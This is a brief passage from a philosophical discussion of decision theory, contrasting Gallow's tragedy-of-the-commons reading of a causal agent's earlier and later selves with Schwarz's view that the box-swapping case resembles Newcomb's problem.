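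Gallow compares the causal agent's earlier and later selves to herders who ruin a shared pasture, each doing what is best from his own position. Schwarz doubts the comparison, because both selves want the same person to have as much money as possible. He thinks the case is more like Newcomb's problem. The predictor knows that a causal agent will swap, so the first box she takes already contains a bill for $100, and by then the best she can do is pay $60 to get rid of it. But when she started, one of the three boxes on the table contained $100, though she had no way to tell which.
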